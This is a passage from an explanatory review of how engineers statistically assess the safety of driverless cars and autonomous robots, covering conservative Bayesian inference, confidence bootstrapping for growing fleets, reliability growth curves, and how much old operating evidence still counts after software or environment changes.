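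Unlike the classical calculation, Bayesian inference can include what engineers knew before the first mile. An assessor describes their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. But a prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can defend that much detail. With thousands of failures in the data, the choice of prior would hardly matter, but with none, the conclusion can depend heavily on a curve that somebody chose for convenience.

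*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend instead of a full prior. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence after the evidence is taken into account.

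Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, repeated the RAND calculation this way. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, and wants 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. The worst prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at the hundredfold target, and the other 10 per cent only just on the wrong side of the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to expose. The odds in the car's favour thus start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply them by 2.11. A run of n fatality-free miles multiplies them by e^(n(p−ε)), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target rate. This gives

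n = ln(2.11) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles.

An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence in the target needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure. At 50 per cent, the same formula gives 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure. Needing fewer miles than RAND therefore depends on higher prior confidence, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem could provide the justification, if it is separate from the learned software and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. However, no amount of failure-free driving can then support a claim that the rate is below the target, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates.

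For a stricter claim, of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the formula requires 186 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues find that a single death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles. This is because the worst prior changes once a death has occurred. Under the new prior, a safe car would be almost perfect, limited only by things like burst tyres, so even one death is strong evidence against the car being safe.

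### A small fleet first

An authority approving a pilot deployment needs to know only that it will probably pass without an accident, not that the system will be safe for its whole life. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that airliner certification already works this way. Flight tests may amount to about 1,000 flights, while a successful type may make hundreds of millions. But few aircraft enter service in the first six months, and the tests need to support confidence only in their flights during that period. Six months of safe operation then support confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

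Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this into a method they call *confidence bootstrapping*. Let a be the assessor's prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability q at each trial. After r safe trials, the probability that the next n will also be safe is the chance of surviving all r + n trials divided by the chance of surviving the first r:

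[a + (1−a)(1−q)^(r+n)] / [a + (1−a)(1−q)^r].

Nobody knows q, so the method takes the worst value. This is not the largest one. A robot that fails at every second crossing would almost certainly have failed already, so a safe record practically clears it of such a fault. A robot that fails once in ten million crossings will probably get through the next thousand too. The worst q lies in between, and Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that no more complicated prior with the same a gives a lower answer. Writing x for (1−q)^r, the chance that a faulty system would have survived the record, gives the bound:

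confidence ≥ the minimum, over x between 0 and 1, of [a + (1−a)x^(1+n/r)] / [a + (1−a)x].

Suppose the university is 90 per cent sure that the robot has no dangerous fault, and the robot has made 1,000 safe crossings. Confidence that the next 1,000 will also be safe is lowest at x = 0.487, where a faulty robot fails about once in 1,390 crossings. Such a robot had a 49 per cent chance of completing the first 1,000 safely, so the safe record reduces the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to about 5.1 per cent. A faulty robot has a 51 per cent chance of failing during the next 1,000 crossings. The risk of a failure in those crossings is therefore 0.051 × 0.51, or 2.6 per cent, which leaves 97.4 per cent confidence that they will all be safe.

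| Length of next step, compared with the safe record | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 89.4% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Equally long | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Twice as long | 75.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Five times | 65.2% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Ten times | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |

Only the ratio n/r appears in the formula, so an authority can set each step as a multiple of the safe record so far. With a = 0.9, requiring 95 per cent confidence allows a next step about three times as long as the record, while requiring 99 per cent allows a step less than a third as long as the record.

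As the step grows, the confidence falls towards the prior, a, but never below it, so large steps seem to make little difference when a is high. With a = 0.9, moving from an equal step to a tenfold one lowers the confidence by less than five percentage points, but only because the record is contributing little and the assessor is relying on the original belief. With a = 0, the bound is zero for any step, so under this method a safe record alone cannot start the process.

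Adding up the maximum risks of successive steps can also overstate the total risk. If the university doubles the record ten times, with a risk of up to 2.6 per cent each time, the sum is 26 per cent, but the total risk cannot exceed 10 per cent because the robot was at most 10 per cent likely to have a dangerous fault at the start. The sum is too high because each step's bound assumes a different worst-case value of q, although the robot's q is the same throughout.

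### Fleets that grow

A record of safe operation supports a limited amount of further operation, which a growing fleet uses up faster. Bishop and colleagues give the example of vehicles at a restricted site, such as a mine, where a safe record supports five times as much further operation. Five vehicles run safely for 24 months, which makes 120 vehicle-months and supports another 600. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use those 600. If the operator instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, they last about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps this period from falling below 15.4 months.

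When vehicles join a fleet at a constant rate, the total amount of operation grows with the square of time. If the next step allows k times as much operation as the safe record so far, it lasts only √(k+1) − 1 times as long as the period that produced the record. For k = 5 this is about 1.45, so one safe year supports about another year and a half rather than five.

The method fits cars on public roads less well, because nobody can plausibly be highly confident that their complex learned software has no dangerous fault. For early testing, Bishop and colleagues replace "no fault" with "a very low accident rate". Their assessor is 80 per cent confident that a test car has at most one accident per 100 million km, and requires 90 per cent confidence in each step, which allows each step to be three times as long as the safe driving so far. One car drives for a month, three cars for the next month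 and nine for the month after. Those 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, enough for the nine cars to run for another 4.3 months. The calculation ignores the small assumed accident rate, which begins to matter after about 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 km a month per car.

An accident ends the calculation, since it proves that the system was not free of dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million km, an accident within the first 100,000 km is a strong warning. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents too. Ordinary statistics can be used once a long record includes many accidents, but this method does not cover the period when there have been only a few.

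### What undermines the calculation

The prior is the assumption most open to challenge, as the difference between the table's columns shows. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that people tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn the true failure rate of any of them. A developer's record of similar products that later proved sound, or verification steps known to catch a certain share of faults, could support the prior better, but this evidence is uncertain too. Bishop and colleagues cite two cases in which confident organisations were badly wrong: early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

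Trials may also not be independent. The robot's 2,995 crossings over fifty days may all fall in one dry spell, and crossings on the same day share the same light, crowds and leaves. If all of a day's crossings tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have closer to fifty independent trials than 2,995. Fifty safe days rule out only a daily failure probability above 5.8 per cent.

Failures can cluster because a vehicle stays in conditions it can't handle, or because one failure corrupts the software's internal state. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) showed mathematically that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the software and has some doubt that test results are independent, a growing run of successes eventually reduces that confidence. A long run without failures is what one would expect from a good system,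 but also from a bad one that fails in rare bursts and hasn't yet met the conditions that trigger them. As the run grows, a conservative assessor has to take the second explanation more seriously.

The past trials must also resemble the future ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and note that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where the later fleet will work. The formulas also assume that the system itself does not change, but developers update driverless cars often. An assessor who wants to count miles driven before an update needs a further argument that the update did no harm, which the next section discusses.

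### When the record omits the kind of failure

An accurate record can still leave out something important. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad calculate the effect of one such omission. They consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a driverless car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but some logs record only that it failed.

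The study is mathematical and uses no data from real cars. It compares four assessors. All start out 90 per cent confident that the monitor fails at no more than 1.09 in ten billion decisions, and all need 95 per cent confidence in the final claim. Two of them know which kind of failure occurred and two do not. Within each pair, one assessor can defend a minimum probability for each kind of failure (one in 10¹⁵), and the other only for the two kinds combined.

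As long as the monitor never fails, all four assessors need the same number of clean decisions. Suppose it fails once, after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions. The following table shows roughly how many more each assessor needs to regain 95 per cent confidence.

| | Minimum for each kind | Minimum only for both combined |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure unknown | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Kind of failure known | 10¹³ | No number is enough |

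At ten decisions a second, 10¹³ decisions would take one car more than 30,000 years.

Knowing which kind of failure occurred makes it harder to regain confidence in a monitor. Suppose the monitor missed a danger. An assessor who knows this has to consider the possibility that nearly all of a good monitor's rare failures would be false alarms, in which case the missed danger is very strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred never considers this possibility, and so regains confidence too easily. If the assessor assumes a minimum failure rate only for the two kinds of failure combined, a good monitor might never miss a danger, and then no amount of later success can restore confidence.

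When logs are incomplete, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor repeat the calculation for every possible mix of failures and use the lowest result. Better logs would help more, but they are hard to produce because nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had not braked. Analysts must reconstruct that from recorded data, and the result depends on their model. The study assumes that the resulting labels are correct. Its reliability targets are illustrative, and its largest numbers are worst cases that follow from the chosen minimums, so neither should be used as requirements for a real monitor. The warning about incomplete logs applies more widely.

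### Growth curves

Developers usually fix faults as they find them, so the failure rate should fall. A performance growth curve describes this trend and projects it forward. If remote operators had to rescue the campus robot 16 times per 1,000 crossings in its first month, 8 times in the second and 4 times in the third, the curve predicts 2 in the fourth. The university can use this forecast to decide how many operators to employ.

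Bishop and Bloomfield give a worst-case bound instead of a best estimate. They show that, under fairly standard assumptions, software that starts with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et) after a period of use t, where e is about 2.718. A fault that causes failures at rate λ, and that developers remove the first time it causes one, is still present after time t with probability e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). Developers have probably removed faults with a higher rate by then, and faults with a lower rate cause failures less often. For ten faults and 10,000 hours of use, the expected rate is at most one failure in about 2,700 hours. The derivation assumes that repairs work and add no new faults.

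Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth curves to 51 months of public data from Waymo, a driverless-car company. The data recorded disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system. The curves predicted future disengagements well, especially after the researchers corrected for past prediction errors. The researchers recommend using the curves to plan road tests but reject using them to decide that a car is safe enough.

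The number of disengagements, or times a driver takes over from the car, is an unreliable measure of danger. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a dangerous moment may pass without anyone noticing. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, which lowers the number even if the remaining dangers are just as common. Companies judged on the number also have a reason to reduce it whether or not the car becomes safer.

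The other reason, which would apply even to perfect data, is that a falling trend over twenty updates does not show that the twenty-first is an improvement, and the safety decision concerns the version about to go on the road. If that update makes the car ten times worse, the curve will keep falling until the failures start to occur. A wrong forecast does more harm when it leads a regulator to approve a dangerous car than when it leads a planner to hire too few operators. Zhao and colleagues suggest that growth curves could supply the prior for a conservative Bayesian calculation. The curves would first need a proven record at very high levels of confidence, such as 99 per cent, where researchers have rarely checked them.

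### Deploying before there is proof

None of these methods can give high confidence in a very low death rate before a driverless car enters service, unless the assessor already had strong grounds for that confidence. Koopman and Wagner (2020) address the resulting circular problem in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. A developer must know how safe the cars are to justify large-scale operation, but only large-scale operation can establish that. They propose separating the expected level of safety from the uncertainty around it. At release, the developer must show that the expected outcome is acceptable. The uncertainty may still be wide enough to include unacceptable outcomes, provided the developer is committed to reducing it quickly.

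One example is a test programme of 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of actual road tests. If there are fifty kinds of dangerous event, each occurring once per 100 million miles on average, the recorded data will probably miss about 37 per cent of them, or about eighteen kinds. Together, those kinds occur about once every 5.4 million miles, so a large fleet will soon meet events that its developers have never seen.

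Koopman and Wagner therefore want four kinds of support for the decision:

- **Validation** by analysis, simulation and testing, as far as is practicable.
- **Engineering rigour**, including established safety standards for the conventional software. Training a learned component on the data reserved for testing it would be a clear violation.
- **Feedback from operation**, including near misses, so that the developer can act before anyone dies. A later section covers the indicators used for this.
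- **Safety culture**, which among other things stops managers from releasing poor software because an update can fix it later.

This is a realistic account of how such decisions have to be made, and a practical one, because no developer could feasibly repeat hundreds of millions of test miles before every update. However, it gives no formula for how much uncertainty is tolerable. Two of its four supports, feedback and safety culture, also depend largely on what the developer does after it has permission. Koopman later expressed doubt about developers' conduct, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that companies had significant incentives to cut corners on safety, to the detriment of other road users (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023).

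### Who bears the early risk

Koopman also objects to bootstrapping itself. The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that using accident-free miles to justify more miles exposes the public to undue risk, as do "probably perfect" arguments, which rest on a prior probability that the system has no faults. Its slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), extend this criticism to phased deployment and conclude that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead, so that progress depends on the argument for safety and not just on the miles.

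In the worked example above, a confidence of 97.4 per cent leaves a 2.6 per cent risk of a dangerous failure in the next step, and a pedestrian at the crossing bears that risk without having agreed to it. If all goes well, the company and later road users benefit. The formula makes the risk explicit but cannot determine whether imposing it is fair. The objection does not refute the mathematics, and bootstrapping on the safety case would still leave some risk in each step. But it would add a reason to stop when an argument in the safety case fails, even if no accident has happened yet.

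Keeping a human driver in the car is one way to protect the public during testing. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, want developers to present a safety case for the human supervision itself, including evidence that the supervisor is alert and able to respond when the automation fails. The article *Safety Drivers for Robocars* concedes that supervised testing still puts the public at risk, but says that what matters is the size of the risk. Like the licensing proposal of 2016, it compares the cars with teenage drivers.

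Comparing driverless cars to teenage drivers is fair in that every road has learners on it, but a teenager's risk gives little guidance on how fast a fleet may grow. A software fault is present in every car that runs the same version, whereas a teenager's bad habit affects only one car.

Another complaint, made in SAE Update's *How safe is safe enough for autonomous vehicles* (2023), is that companies alone decide what is safe enough, using secret criteria, while industry-sponsored state laws prevent cities from having a say. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* brings law, regulation and a broader range of ethical issues into the question. For example, a fleet might reduce a city's road deaths from ten a year to eight while raising pedestrian deaths from two to four. It would pass a test based on total deaths, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

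Confidence bootstrapping could help reduce the secrecy, because the calculation depends on a few inputs that a company could publish before each step: its prior and the evidence for it, the length of the safe record, the length of the proposed step, and its definition of failure. A city could then recalculate the risk with a different prior. For a step as long as the record, lowering the prior from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the risk from 2.6 to 17 per cent.

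## How much old evidence survives a change

Most reliability calculations treat a system and its surroundings as fixed. Suppose the campus robot has made 2,995 crossings without a failure, enough to reject a failure probability above 1 in 1,000. If the university then sends it to the rainier second campus, or its makers install new vision software, somebody has to decide how many of those crossings still count as evidence.

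### All or nothing

Organisations often count either all of the old evidence or none of it. Counting all of it can lead to overconfidence. On the rainier campus, the imaginary robot failed more than four times as often as one would predict from its record on the first campus.

Discarding all the evidence from before a change is wasteful. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest this is "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability but seldom does, so the old record usually loses only some of its relevance. The rule is also hard to combine with frequent updates. The robot needs fifty days to rebuild its record,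 so a developer who updates the software every month would never finish rebuilding it.

### A deployment as a mix of scenarios

A TOD includes how often each condition occurs, so an assessor can treat it as a probability distribution over scenarios. If type i makes up a share tᵢ of the scenarios and the system fails in that type with probability qᵢ, the overall failure probability is

p = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + t₃q₃ + …

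Suppose a robot fails in 1 in 1,000 adverse scenarios, such as wet crossings after dark, and in 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones. If 14 per cent of its scenarios are adverse, its overall probability of failure per scenario is 0.14 × 0.001 + 0.86 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.000149. If that percentage changes, so does the overall probability, even though the robot is the same.

| Share of adverse scenarios | Overall failure probability |
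|---|---|
| 9% | 0.000099 |
| 14% | 0.000149 |
| 40% | 0.000406 |

Reweighting replaces the old shares with the new ones and keeps the failure rates. It requires logs that record the conditions and the software version. Salako and Muhammad give an example of a suitably narrow "slice" of a log: urban driving on a dry day, at a junction with signals, at 10–15 metres per second, with software version 5.2. Analysts can add some of these labels later, as they did in a large American field trial of connected vehicles by reviewing the video and noting the weather, lighting and road layout.

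A clean record still limits how high the failure probability can be in the new place, even though it does not show the failure rate for each type of scenario. If the share of adverse scenarios rises from 14 to 40 per cent, no type becomes more than 40/14 = 2.86 times as common. The overall failure probability can therefore be at most 2.86 times the old one, provided the rate within each type stays the same. To show that it is below 0.001 in the new place, the assessor must show that it was below 0.00035 in the old one. That takes about 8,600 clean scenarios instead of 2,995, so each old scenario provides about a third as much evidence as a new one.

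This fails completely for a scenario type the system has never met. If snow makes up 2 per cent of scenarios on the new campus and never fell on the old one, the snow term in the formula is 0.02 × q, where q, the probability of failure in snow, could be anything from 0 to 1. Snow alone could produce a failure probability twenty times the limit of 0.001, and no number of snow-free crossings narrows that range. The old record also contains no evidence to support an engineer's guess that snow is about as hard as heavy rain. Shakeri notes that new scenario types can also appear without a move.

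A team first has to notice that a condition is new. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build an ODD from recorded conditions instead of an expert's list. Each record gets a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The method combines the values for a new condition as

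α = 1 − (1−α₁)(1−α₂)(1−α₃)…

and places the condition inside the ODD if α reaches a threshold. Two nearby records with values of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A cruder method draws the smallest convex shape around all the records. If the robot has been out in warm rain and in dry frost, that shape also contains light freezing rain, which the robot has never met.

The kernel method shows where records exist, but not how many. It merges repeated records of the same condition, so one visit affects the boundary as much as 10,000 visits do. It could identify snow as a new condition, but there may still be very little evidence for a condition inside the boundary.

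### The no-worse-than assumption

Assessors who cannot estimate the separate failure rates may still have reason to think that a change did no harm. The no-worse-than assumption states this as a probability. If X_A is the unknown failure probability before the change and X_B the one after it, then

Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ.

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for such a belief. One of the strongest is an added safety monitor that can stop the machine independently. If the monitor only adds protection, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would also fail, so X_B cannot exceed X_A. A similar argument applies to repairing a known fault, although repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Evidence that a replacement was built with better methods is weaker, because it concerns the products of those methods in general, and this particular replacement may be unusually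 poor.

The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, should reflect how often arguments of the same kind have turned out wrong. If 6 of a developer's last 200 repairs made the product less reliable, φ is about 0.97. That figure is too high if some harmful repairs went unnoticed.

Testing in deliberately harsh conditions can also justify the assumption. Suppose 40 per cent of the scenarios in a test programme are adverse, compared with 9 per cent in the planned deployment. In the example above, the failure probability is 0.000406 in the test and 0.000099 in service, so failure-free tests support a conservative claim about service. This works if the testers overrepresent the scenario types in which the system fails more often and leave the mix within each type unchanged. It doesn't work if they choose the wrong types or if their test generator distorts them. For example, a sprinkler on a test track wets the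 road but doesn't produce the glare of headlights on a rainy evening.

### Combining the old and new records

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, combine this assumption with clean records from both settings. Their example is an unchanged car in one city, with autumn and winter as the old TOD and spring and summer as the new one. They use conservative Bayesian inference, and the assessor states three beliefs:

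- Pr(X_A ≤ ε) = θ: the car meets a strict target ε in the old TOD, with confidence θ.
- Pr(X_B ≤ ε) = θ: it meets the same target in the new TOD, with the same confidence.
- Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ: the new TOD is no worse than the old one.

The car then completes n_A scenarios in the old TOD and n_B in the new one without a failure. For one pair of failure probabilities, the chance of both clean records is

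L = (1−X_A)^(n_A) × (1−X_B)^(n_B).

The theorem gives the confidence that X_B is no higher than a required limit p_r, which is less strict than ε:

confidence = the minimum, over all priors that satisfy the three beliefs, of E[L, counting only cases with X_B ≤ p_r] / E[L].

Here E is the average over the prior. The denominator covers every way the two clean records could have arisen, and the numerator covers only those in which the car is good enough in the new TOD.

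In the numerical example, ε is 1 in 10,000, p_r is 1 in 1,000, θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.9. Adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of the old TOD and 9 per cent of the new one, which is a reason to believe that the new TOD is no worse, but setting φ at 0.9 is still a judgement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, with 200 clean scenarios in the new TOD, confidence rises from 0.844 to about 0.899 as the number of clean old scenarios goes from 0 to 1,000. The 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones, or roughly eight old scenarios for each new one.

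### Why the old record stops helping

The reported gain levels off because assessors cannot use the old record to test the assumption that connects it to the new setting. However well the car drove in winter, the assessor still sees a 10 per cent chance that it drives worse in summer.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) had already shown in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that, under beliefs of this form, more favourable evidence from the old setting can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence. Their worst-case prior contains four possibilities. The following version of it satisfies all three beliefs in the 2026 example.

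| Possibility | Prior probability | X_A | X_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both settings | 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Bad in both | 0.1 | just over 0.001 | just over 0.001 |
| Perfect in the old, bad in the new | 0.1 | 0 | just over 0.001 |
| Always fails in the old, good in the new | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |

With 200 clean new scenarios and no old ones, this prior gives a confidence of 82.7 per cent. One clean old scenario lowers it to 80.7 per cent, because it rules out the car that always fails in the old setting but is good in the new one. Further clean old scenarios make the car that is bad in both settings less likely, so confidence rises to 84.7 per cent at 1,000 old scenarios and peaks at 85.8 per cent near 2,200.

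After that, confidence falls. Even a car that fails once in 10,000 scenarios would probably fail at least once over many thousands of them, so as a flawless record grows, it becomes more likely that the car is perfect in the old setting. Under this prior, a car that is perfect in the old setting is bad in the new one. Confidence is 75.5 per cent after 10,000 old scenarios and 53 per cent after 20,000.

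This calculation also casts doubt on the figures published in 2026. The guaranteed minimum cannot be higher than the result from any prior that the stated beliefs allow, but this prior gives 0.827 and 0.847, which are below the published 0.844 and 0.899. The paper omits the proof, so its calculation may include a further constraint. Until that is clear, the qualitative result that old evidence helps somewhat, within limits, is safer to use than the numbers.

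A stronger assumption removes the decline. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call it unconditional improvement: the new system is no worse with probability φ *whatever* the old failure probability was. An added monitor can justify this, because it protects a nearly perfect car as well as a poor one. A replacement built with better methods usually cannot, because if the old product turns out to be exceptionally good, the new one may well not match it. Under this assumption, confidence approaches the following limit as the old record grows:

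φ(1−ε)^(n_B) / [φ(1−ε)^(n_B) + (1−φ)(1−p_r)^(n_B)].

With no new scenarios, the limit is φ. With φ = 0.9 and 200 clean new scenarios, the limit is 91.5 per cent. This result applies only when the old record is very long, and the 2022 paper left the general solution to later work.

These results also assume that scenarios are independent. Salako and Zhao found that when test runs may be correlated, a record without failures can give less confidence than one with a few failures.

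### Moving to harder conditions

The example from 2026 moves from winter to summer, but permission is usually extended to harder conditions, such as rain, darkness or heavier traffic. If the university had a summer record and wanted to operate in winter, the weather statistics that supported φ = 0.9 would be evidence against the assumption.

Harder conditions also weaken the belief that the robot meets the strict target. In the made-up example, the robot just meets a target of 0.0001 when 9 per cent of scenarios are adverse. It misses the target at 14 per cent, and at 40 per cent it fails at about four times the target rate. An assessor who was 80 per cent confident that the robot met the target in the easy setting has no reason to carry that figure over to the hard one.

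A move to seemingly milder conditions can still make failure more likely. Suppose only 9 per cent of scenarios in the new summer deployment are adverse, but most of these involve low sun, in which the robot fails twice as often as in rain. The overall probability of failure is then 0.09 × 0.002 + 0.91 × 0.00001 = 0.000189, higher than the winter figure of 0.000149. Counting adverse scenarios supports the assumption only if they are about equally difficult in both places.

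One option is to restrict the new deployment until the assumption is believable again. At a campus where 40 per cent of scenarios are adverse, the university could keep the robot indoors for about three-quarters of those, which would cut the adverse share of the remaining scenarios to 14 per cent. This keeps the old evidence usable but gives up most of the extension. Otherwise the university has to collect evidence in adverse conditions, through stress tests or supervised operation.

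### When the software changes

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues calculated how many fatality-free miles a driverless car needs to drive after a change, using the same formula for a new software version and a new city. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. Combined with the strong prior belief described earlier, this gives 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The number of fatality-free miles the new version needs to support the same claim depends on φ.

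| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1 per cent adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80 per cent, the new version needs far more driving than the old one did, even though the assessor has more evidence. This is because the assessor stated a direct belief about the old version's safety but only compared the new version with the old. If a design review also supports a direct belief about the new version, the assessor should include that belief, as the 2026 framework does for a new TOD.

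To use these results, a developer needs strong prior confidence, a long record without a death, and a defensible value for φ after each update. A later extension, which Salako and Muhammad cite, adds prior confidence that the software has no faults. It shows how earlier operation can improve claims when there is little data from after the change.

Using everything the assessor believes about the old software's reliability as the prior for the new software seems cautious but is optimistic, even if the new software is certainly better, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

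Suppose the old program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. Its replacement is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 runs, so it is clearly an improvement. Both then pass 20 tests. A program that fails half the time would almost never pass 20 in a row, so the old program's expected failure probability drops to about 1 in 2 million. A program that fails once in 100 runs would pass all 20 tests 82 per cent of the time, so the replacement's expected failure probability is still about 1 in 220. An assessor who used the old program's prior for the replacement would wrongly put that probability at about 1 in 2 million.

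Before a replacement system is tested, a small doubt about whether it is as reliable as the old one can dominate the estimate of its failure probability. If the old system is known to fail once in 10,000 uses and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that its replacement is no worse, the worst-case expected failure probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 1 in 100. This worst case assumes that the replacement, if it is worse, fails every time, because the assessor's belief doesn't limit how much worse it could be. That limit has to come from new tests or from a separate bound on the new system's failure rate.

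### What regression tests and simulation add

Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting the no-worse-than assumption with regression test libraries and accelerated testing in simulators. The value of these tests depends on how testers choose the scenarios. A library of past failures mainly checks for old faults, whereas a random sample of scenarios from the deployment can also catch new ones.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an update contains a new fault that affects 1 scenario in 1,000. A random sample of 500 scenarios would miss this fault 61 per cent of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only to 6.3 per cent. A clean result on 3,000 scenarios lowers it to about 0.5 per cent. If this fault is the only way the update could do harm, φ rises from 0.90 to 0.937 after the smaller test and to about 0.995 after the larger one. The gain is smaller if the developers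 tuned the update on the same scenarios, since it may then pass them without working well on others. An assessor who uses these tests to raise φ shouldn't count them again as clean scenarios in the new record.

Simulation makes the larger test affordable and lets testers run both versions through identical scenarios. Some simulator errors then matter less, because they affect both versions alike, but others affect one version more than the other. For example, if the simulator doesn't draw reflections on wet tarmac and the new vision software handles them worse than the old, the new version will look no worse in simulation but fail more often on the road.

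### Comparing the test scenarios with the deployment

A random sample is useful only if it comes from the right distribution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure the mismatch between a test suite and a TOD with the total variation distance:

D = ½ × the sum, over all categories, of |share in the suite − share in the TOD|.

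Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A test suite with 14 per cent adverse scenarios and a deployment with 9 per cent are 0.05 apart.

The share of each category can be counted in the suite but is uncertain in the deployment. The method therefore starts from a prior estimate, perhaps from weather archives or traffic surveys, and gives it the weight of n₀ observations. If k of n observed scenarios fall into a category with a prior share of y, the new estimate is (n₀y + k)/(n₀ + n). Suppose the university expects 5 per cent of crossings on the second campus to be wet, but 8 of the first 20 are. The new estimate is 33 per cent if the prior has a weight of 5, and 22.5 per cent if it has a weight of 20. For weights in that range, a suite with 10 per cent wet crossings is between 0.125 and 0.23 away from the deployment. The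 wider this interval is, the more the answer still depends on the prior.

The published example has five factors with two levels each, which makes 32 categories, and a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately contains extra bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic. The reported distances range from 0.001 to 0.005, where 0 is a perfect match. Each equals 0.366 × n₀/(n₀ + 1,600), which is what the formula gives if the suite's own 1,600 scenarios also serve as the observations of the deployment. The suite is then compared mostly with itself, which would explain the almost perfect match. Its distance from the prior estimate is about 0.37. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that both distributions may come from the same limited data and share its biases. An assessor who wants to transfer evidence needs observations from the place where the system will work.

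The comparison also requires the same categories on both sides and treats the observed scenarios as independent. It covers only conditions inside the ODD, so if the ODD excluded snow, snow would not count, however often it fell. Factors can also be related. If 20 per cent of crossings are wet and 30 per cent are dark, multiplying the two gives 6 per cent that are both, but the true figure could be 12 per cent in a place where it rains mostly in winter, when the days are short.

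Even an accurate distance does not show whether a deployment is easier or harder than the test suite. Deployments with 9 and 19 per cent adverse scenarios are both 0.05 away from a suite with 14 per cent, although the first is easier than the suite and the second is harder. A small distance can also hide a large change in safety, because the failure probabilities in two settings can differ by as much as the distance between them. If the distance were 0.0045, and the system always failed in the scenarios that became more common and never in the others, its failure probability would rise by 0.0045, which is four and a half times the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the old record was supposed to support.

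## Which changes require a new evaluation

Someone has to notice a change and decide that it matters before an assessor can work out how much the old safety record is still worth. Suppose the campus robot's makers send out an update that makes it steer around puddles. The makers know exactly what they changed but would rather not pay for tests. The university, which will take the blame for an accident, has never seen the code. A new clean record takes fifty days, and if the robot has to stay in its shed for that long, the mail room will have to go back to using bicycles.

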